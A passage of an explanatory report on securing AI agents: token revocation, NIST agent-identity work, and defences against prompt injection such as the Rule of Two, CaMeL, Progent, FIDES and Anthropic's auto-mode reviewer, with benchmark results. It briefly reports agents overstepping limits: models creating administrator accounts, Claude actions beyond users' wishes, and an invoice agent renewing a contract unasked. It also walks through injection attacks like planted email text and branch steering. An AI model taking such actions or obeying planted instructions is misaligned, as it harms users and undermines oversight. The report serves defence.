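| The token expires five minutes later | 150 | £6,000 |
| The gateway receives a revocation notice after 10 seconds | 5 | £200 |
| The token has 10 uses left | Up to 10 | Up to £400 |

The notice in the third row could use CAEP (Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol), which lets a login server notify other services immediately that they should withdraw access. CAEP works only with services that subscribe to the notices and act on them. The use limit works even if nobody detects the problem. South recommends such limits for fast agents, because an agent may be able to take hundreds of actions within an expiry time that seems short to a person.

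Tokens that agents can narrow without contacting the issuer are harder to withdraw. The first agent may pass restricted copies to several others before the manager revokes its access, and South finds no clear way to cancel all the copies immediately.

South warns that revoking a retired agent's tokens may leave its registration and trust relationships in place, and somebody could use them later. The company should also delete the agent's identity everywhere and remove it from other systems' access lists. SCIM, a standard for creating and deleting employee accounts across many applications, could automate this, and an experimental draft extends it to agents. The company must also look for credentials the agent created itself, like the administrator accounts that OpenAI's models made.

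### What NIST has published

NIST's work on agent identity began with a concept paper that Booth and colleagues published on 5 February 2026. They asked how companies identify agents, which standards those companies use and where the standards need to change. Galluzzo (2026) says in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the concept paper received more than 600 formal responses.

NIST's proposed project has a narrower scope than its title suggests. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project doesn't aim to manage outside agents from untrusted sources, though later versions might. This excludes a shopping agent that uses a customer's password on a retailer's website. NIST has reason to start with agents inside one organisation, where existing standards work best, but the results will be less useful for the cases that most need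 new standards.

On 15 September 2026, NIST (2026) announced the final version of NISTIR 8587, its guidelines on protecting tokens. The guidelines are meant to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers, so they mainly address theft. In their August article, Fisher and Galluzzo recommend short-lived tokens that have narrow permissions and work at only one service, and they say companies can already issue them.

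On 27 October, Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the promised follow-up to that article, on the principles behind durable agent identity systems.

NIST has not yet moved from principles to a tested system. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has released a summary of the comments it received and opened an online resource hub, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the term some US government pages now use for AI.) The centre is still asking for views on whether to build a demonstration.

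### Whether existing standards are enough

Fisher and Galluzzo argue that today's identity standards are the foundation for securing agents. Otsuka and colleagues argue that the gaps are structural and that "more engineering effort alone will not close them". They list five: proving an agent's intent, tracing long chains of delegation, ensuring that a credential belongs to one uncompromised agent, monitoring agents across an organisation, and keeping the overhead of these checks manageable.

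The NIST article makes the more modest claim, since it says the standards will still need to evolve. Its case is strong for agents inside one company. Otsuka and colleagues themselves rate SPIFFE as ready for production and report that the payments company Block runs it with WIMSE and OAuth. SPIFFE was also designed for software, which weakens their argument that designers can't adapt identity systems made for people.

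The problems with long delegation chains look more like unfinished engineering than a structural barrier. Uber's system suggests that one company can preserve the chain from person to tool, and transaction tokens may soon give others a standard way to do something similar. For handovers between companies, the companies still need to agree on whom to trust and what each permission means, which could take years but is possible in principle.

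Otsuka and colleagues have a better case on monitoring. If a company blocks every agent without an official identity, some employees will move their agents where the company can't see them. A looser rule would admit agents that nobody has checked. Better tokens don't remove this tradeoff, although simpler registration would ease it.

In a response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, says that agents need detailed answers about permissions, but the identity systems that provide them are "still maturing" in use. Many companies still give agents static keys, so for now they would gain more from adopting the published standards than from waiting for new ones.

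Otsuka and colleagues are most clearly right about intent, since no token can prove that an agent's reasons for a request are sound. But no identity standard has done this for people either. A bank's login system can confirm which clerk approved a transfer, but it can't detect that a fraudster tricked her over the phone. Whether this is a gap in identity standards depends on what one expects them to do.

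Suppose the support manager's email assistant has every protection described here. Its token identifies the manager, the assistant and the mail provider, permits one email, expires in five minutes and works only with the assistant's key. The stranger's message asks for the supplier contract. The assistant asks the login server for permission to send one email, which is part of its job, and the server issues the token. The assistant then signs its request to the mail provider, which finds every field correct and sends the contract to the stranger. The login server could also limit the token to one recipient, but that would not stop this, because the assistant takes the recipient's address from the complaint it is answering.

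## Limiting what an agent may do after reading untrusted content

The stranger got the contract because the login server and the mail provider checked only the assistant's credentials, even though it had just read his email. Another group of defences makes an agent's permissions depend on what it has read as well as on whose credential it holds. For example, the assistant might be allowed to email anyone while the manager's request is the only text in its context. Once it has read the complaints, it could email only addresses she had supplied herself.

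*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to a security model that K. J. Biba published in 1977. In Biba's model, a program that reads untrustworthy data drops to that data's level of trust and can no longer change anything above that level.

These defences restrict the agent after it reads any email from a stranger, so they don't rely on a filter to recognise that the email is hostile. The reason, according to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), is that "unsafe behavior can arise from influence, not content alone". Microsoft advises designers to assume that an attacker or a mistake by the model can cause the agent to do anything it could do for its user.

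### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a simple design rule. An agent that works without supervision may have at most two of these three properties in one session:

- It can process untrusted input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have a person approve its actions or pass some other reliable check. A new session starts with an empty context.

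Meta's main example is an email assistant much like the support manager's, which has all three properties. She could remove any one of them.

| Property removed | Change to the assistant | What the manager loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads mail only from senders she trusts | Summaries of complaints from new customers |
| Private data | It sees a public complaints form but not her mailbox or the orders | Replies that draw on a customer's history |
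| Outside effects | It sends mail only to approved addresses, or after she has checked the draft | Automatic replies to strangers |

Removing outside effects would probably suit her best, because the assistant could still read everything and she would have to check only some of its outgoing mail.

Unlike the lethal trifecta, the rule also covers harm other than leaks. The refund agent would need supervision because it reads strangers' emails, can access the payment system and pays out money.

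An agent can change properties during a session if the change breaks the attacker's path. For example, it might browse the web without private data and then gain access to internal systems, if it permanently loses the ability to communicate. The loss must be permanent because the web pages remain in the agent's context.

The rule's protection doesn't depend on the model resisting an attack. But Meta supports the rule with hypothetical examples rather than measurements. An agent with only two of the properties can also still do some kinds of harm. For example, an assistant with no private data could send spam in the shop's name. Meta lists spam, the agent's own mistakes and false statements in its answers among the problems the rule doesn't solve.

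### Keeping reading apart from acting

The Rule of Two identifies risky combinations but leaves the design to the developer. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) offer six designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so each design restricts what the agent can do. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

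| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Almost nothing, because the model never reads it |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | Change the details of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
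| Dual LLM | One model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Another uses tools but never sees the text | Corrupt a value that passes between them |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Corrupt a value in the program |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

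The dual-model design comes from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). Willison wanted an assistant that could update his to-do list from a colleague's email without obeying instructions in his other emails.

Suppose the manager asks her assistant to send today's delivery schedule to the warehouse. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant first writes a plan to read the schedule and then email it to the warehouse's address. An instruction hidden in the schedule can't add a step or change the address, because ordinary software holds the assistant to the plan. The instruction could still make the assistant write in the email that there are no deliveries today.

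Fixing an agent's plan in advance helps much less when the task is to answer a stranger. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a user who asks an assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants. The plan must include a search and a reply, so hidden text in the email can make the assistant search more widely and put the results in its reply, perhaps encoded in invisible characters.

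### One email request through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, also checks the values that fill in the plan. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" against these attacks in two and a half years and thought CaMeL had finally changed that.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the work among three components. A planning model takes the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

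Suppose the manager writes, "Send the kettle contract to our accountant. You'll find her address in her emails." The planning model might produce this:

```python
emails = search_mail("accountant")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the accountant's address", emails)
contract = open_file("kettle-contract.pdf")
send_mail(to=address, attachment=contract)
```

A stranger has emailed the shop, falsely giving his own address as the accountant's new one and telling the assistant to delete her earlier messages.

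1. **Planning.** The planning model writes the four lines before the software opens any email.
2. **Reading.** The search returns the accountant's messages and the stranger's, and the quarantined model reads them all. It can't delete anything, because it has no tools and the program has no line that deletes mail.
3. **Extraction.** The quarantined model believes the stranger and returns his address. The interpreter stores it as `address` without showing it to the planning model.
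4. **Labelling.** The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. The address came from outside email. The contract came from the shop's files, and only the manager and the supplier may read it.
5. **Checking.** Before the last line runs, a policy examines these labels. The shop's policy lets a private file go only to its permitted readers or to an address that the manager typed herself. The stranger's address is neither, so the interpreter stops and asks her.

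The accountant's real address would have failed the same check, since it also came from an email. CaMeL can establish only that the manager didn't supply the address, not whether the address is correct, so she has to decide whether to use it.

The attack from the previous section fails earlier. When the manager asks only for a summary of the overnight complaints, the program has no line that sends mail, so the stranger's request can't make it send the contract.

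Labels also have to follow values through calculations. Nikolaou and colleagues rank data from most to least trusted as built-in values, the user's own words, outside data and the quarantined model's output. If these ranks run from 0 to 3 and the program computes *z* from *x* and *y*, then

label(*z*) = max(label(*x*), label(*y*))

A single untrusted ingredient therefore makes the result untrusted, however many trusted ones go into it.

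CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add a tool call to the program or pass a value to a tool when the policy forbids it. The guarantee depends on a sensible policy, correct labels and a trustworthy user request. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a user who pastes a stranger's text into her request makes the labels wrong from the start.

The interpreter can have gaps too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that such a guarantee covers only what the interpreter tracks, and gives two examples from CaMeL where the tracking is incomplete. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, where an error can change a program's path in ways that are hard to analyse beforehand.

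FIDES, a related approach from Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft, labels data for integrity (whether to trust it) and confidentiality (who may see it). It then applies fixed rules to those labels to determine which actions can go ahead. It can also hide selected information from the model.

### CaMeL's successors

CaMeL checks each tool call just before it happens, so a long job may fail at the last step. CaMeLoT, built by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before it starts. In their example, a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeLoT maps every path the program could take and searches for one that reaches the disconnection without approval. If it finds one, it sends a description of that path to the planning model, which tries to repair the program.

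CaMeLoT catches problems with the order of steps, which CaMeL has no natural way to express. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to keep its map finite, so it may reject some safe programs. It leaves checks that depend on actual values to CaMeL.

Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect because the planning model can't know in advance what the screen will show. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planning model write branches for the situations the agent might encounter. Nobody can add a branch later, but an attacker can use a fake button or hidden page element to steer the agent into a dangerous branch that already exists. The paper calls this *branch steering*.

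A plan for booking a courier might include a branch that enters the shop's password if the website asks for it. A fake login box on another site could trigger that branch. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (October 2026) proposed giving each branch its own permitted destinations and tools, so the login branch could enter the password only on the courier's site. The system also asks the user during planning for any critical value that no approved source can supply. It protects better than a fixed plan alone, but only if the list of permitted destinations is correct.

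### Rules for each tool call

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild their agents. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a check between an existing agent and its tools. A policy lists the tools the agent may call and the arguments it may use, and the software blocks all other calls. For example, a rule might let the agent send Slack messages only to the user.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues use the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed:

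1. The first policy lets the agent search for Alice's email and do nothing else.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The policy model proposes permission to read mail and post to Slack. This expands the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The policy model restricts posting to that name, and the change takes effect automatically because it only removes permissions.
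4. One of the recent emails contains planted text asking for a copy of the inbox. Even if the policy model falls for it and proposes permission to send email, that is another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, makes the comparison, so an attacker can't change the result with persuasive text. Progent therefore guarantees that an agent's permissions never grow without approval. It assumes that the first policy is reasonable and that whoever approves expansions will recognise a bad one.

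On the AgentDojo benchmark, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. In that test, Shi and colleagues approved every policy expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The result therefore suggests that the policy model rarely proposed what the attacker needed, but it doesn't measure the guarantee. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

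### How much useful work remains

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. The model processed about 2.8 times as much input and produced about 2.7 times as much output.

In its developers' tests, Progent barely reduced the agent's usefulness. When Narisetty and colleagues tested it with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, Progent still cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. But the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. The small model also wrote Progent's policies, which may explain much of the loss.

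Narisetty and colleagues then tailored an attack to Progent, disguising the malicious action as a harmless step that the user had already authorised. It succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, given how badly twelve earlier defences did against tailored attacks, but the researchers acknowledge that their attack may have been weak. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this type.

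AgentDojo is also an easy test for any defence that commits the agent to a plan early, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced 60 tasks that all require this. In these tasks, text from third parties often contains instructions that the agent should follow, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. The table shows the AgentDyn results for agents running on GPT-4o. DRIFT, one of the defences in the table, makes an initial plan and uses a second check to decide whether the agent may depart from it.

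| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL's perfect security score means little here, since an agent that did nothing would get the same score. Progent did better with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completing 25% of tasks when there was no attack. Li and colleagues found that Progent had trouble choosing the right permissions from a large set of tools, and its errors accumulated until it had blocked almost everything useful.

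The test is somewhat unfair to the strict designs. Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, but CaMeL relies on asking when it can't trust a value. Three of the researchers also helped create DRIFT. But these objections don't fully explain the drop from 53% to zero, because a fixed program can't handle a task that requires changing it.

Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in the data it reads, is a less strict defence that kept more of the agent's usefulness. It completed 53.4% of the tasks under attack, but 9.0% of attacks succeeded. That level of risk may be tolerable for an agent that suggests restaurants, but not for one that makes payments.

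These losses matter more for agents whose work often requires a change of plan. The refund agent could nearly always follow one program: extract the order number, look up the order, check the refund rules, and pay the original card. The manager's general assistant would often need to do something that nobody could have predicted from her request.

### Attacks that remain

False information can lead an agent to a bad result even when it takes no forbidden action. Suppose the refund agent follows its fixed program, and a customer lies about a broken kettle. The order exists, the amount is right and the money goes to the original card, but the shop has paid a refund it didn't owe. The usual remedies, such as asking the customer for a photograph or to return the kettle, don't depend on the model.

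Planted text can also corrupt an agent's answer. A hidden sentence might lead the assistant to report that a serious safety complaint had been resolved, and the manager would ignore it. CaMeL's developers and Shi and colleagues explicitly leave this kind of harm out of scope, because their systems restrict an agent's actions, not the text it writes. The harm grows as people rely more on what agents tell them.

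A program's behaviour can also leak information. Suppose a program loads a page from an outside website only if the shop's sales have fallen. The request contains no private data, but whoever runs the website learns that sales are down. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind against their own system, one involving an error the attacker could trigger.

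The hardest tasks to secure are those in which a stranger's text is supposed to cause an action. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of adding a meeting to a calendar if an email requests one. They consider working out which of these tasks can be secured to be the deepest open problem in this area. For now, most systems ask the user before acting.

### People who approve too much

How well asking the user works as a safeguard depends on how much attention she gives to the question. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the 93% approval rate mentioned earlier, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

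Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Once in each coding session, the text of a permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

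Anthropic benefits commercially if people let its agents run without interruption. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. But even if they were three times as careful, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

Asking people less often should help, but it probably won't be enough. They missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start of the sessions, before they had seen many prompts. They also need to be asked questions they can answer.

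One option is for users to approve a whole plan rather than each action. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many of those plans for being clumsy rather than dangerous, but they evidently read them. Plan approval works well with CaMeL, which writes the program before the agent reads anything untrusted. The manager could see that the assistant intended to send the contract to an address from her mailbox, though she would still have to check the address later.

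Another option is to ask for approval only for actions that are hard to undo. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends firm limits and approval for payments, changes to live systems and the movement of sensitive data. It advises showing the reviewer what will happen, to what and where, rather than just the name of a tool. The manager might approve "Allow send_mail?" without thinking, but she would probably stop at "Send the supplier contract to an address that first appeared in last night's complaint?" A system that tracks where values come from can supply that detail.

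Agents should also need approval to make new commitments. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices the company's document-signing subscription is about to expire and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be permitted, but renewal commits the company to a contract, and the agent's task did not include doing that.

### What products use in late 2026

Anthropic has replaced many of these prompts with a model that reviews the agent's actions. Its auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. On 22 October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Users can still choose to approve actions themselves.

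In auto mode, one check scans what the agent reads and adds a warning to anything that looks like planted instructions. A separate model then reviews actions that could do real damage. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the web pages or files the agent read, so planted text can't reach it directly. This design borrows the idea of separating reading from judging but doesn't use CaMeL's labels. Anthropic accepts that the reviewing model sometimes can't tell whether the agent found a value or made it up.

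The reviewing model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) in the experiment with testers. Combining its decisions with the testers' would have caught only six more. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, auto mode missed 17%. In those misses, it usually identified the danger but treated a vague request as permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

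Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against planted text. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. But only 0.09% succeeded on average without auto mode, so the test is weak evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

Microsoft offers a defense closer to the research designs. Its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's documentation, labels pass automatically from one tool call to the next, and the software enforces the policy before a sensitive tool runs. Developers still have to label their data correctly. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed version treats unlabeled data as trusted, so a missed label silently removes the protection.

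OpenAI's guide advises companies to follow the same principle, that untrusted content must not be able to authorise a consequential action by itself. It does not describe OpenAI's own products. The guide also warns against relying only on a reviewing model to prevent something that must never happen automatically. By that standard, a shop using auto mode would still need the refund gateway's fixed payment limit.

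Microsoft says most agents now in use rely on a defensive instruction or a handwritten list of permitted actions. Stricter methods take more work. In CaMeL, for example, the planning model writes code to handle results it hasn't seen, so every tool needs a description of exactly what it returns. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, calls writing these descriptions a modest, one-time job. It may be a bigger job for a company that uses hundreds of tools from outside suppliers, who can change them at any time.

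Progent avoids the rebuilding, but it blocked most of the useful work on open-ended tasks. People buy a general assistant to do whatever they ask, so its developer has a strong reason to accept some risk rather than restrict it that much. Restrictions would block much less of the useful work at the refund shop, because its agent does one job and a fixed program could handle nearly all of it.
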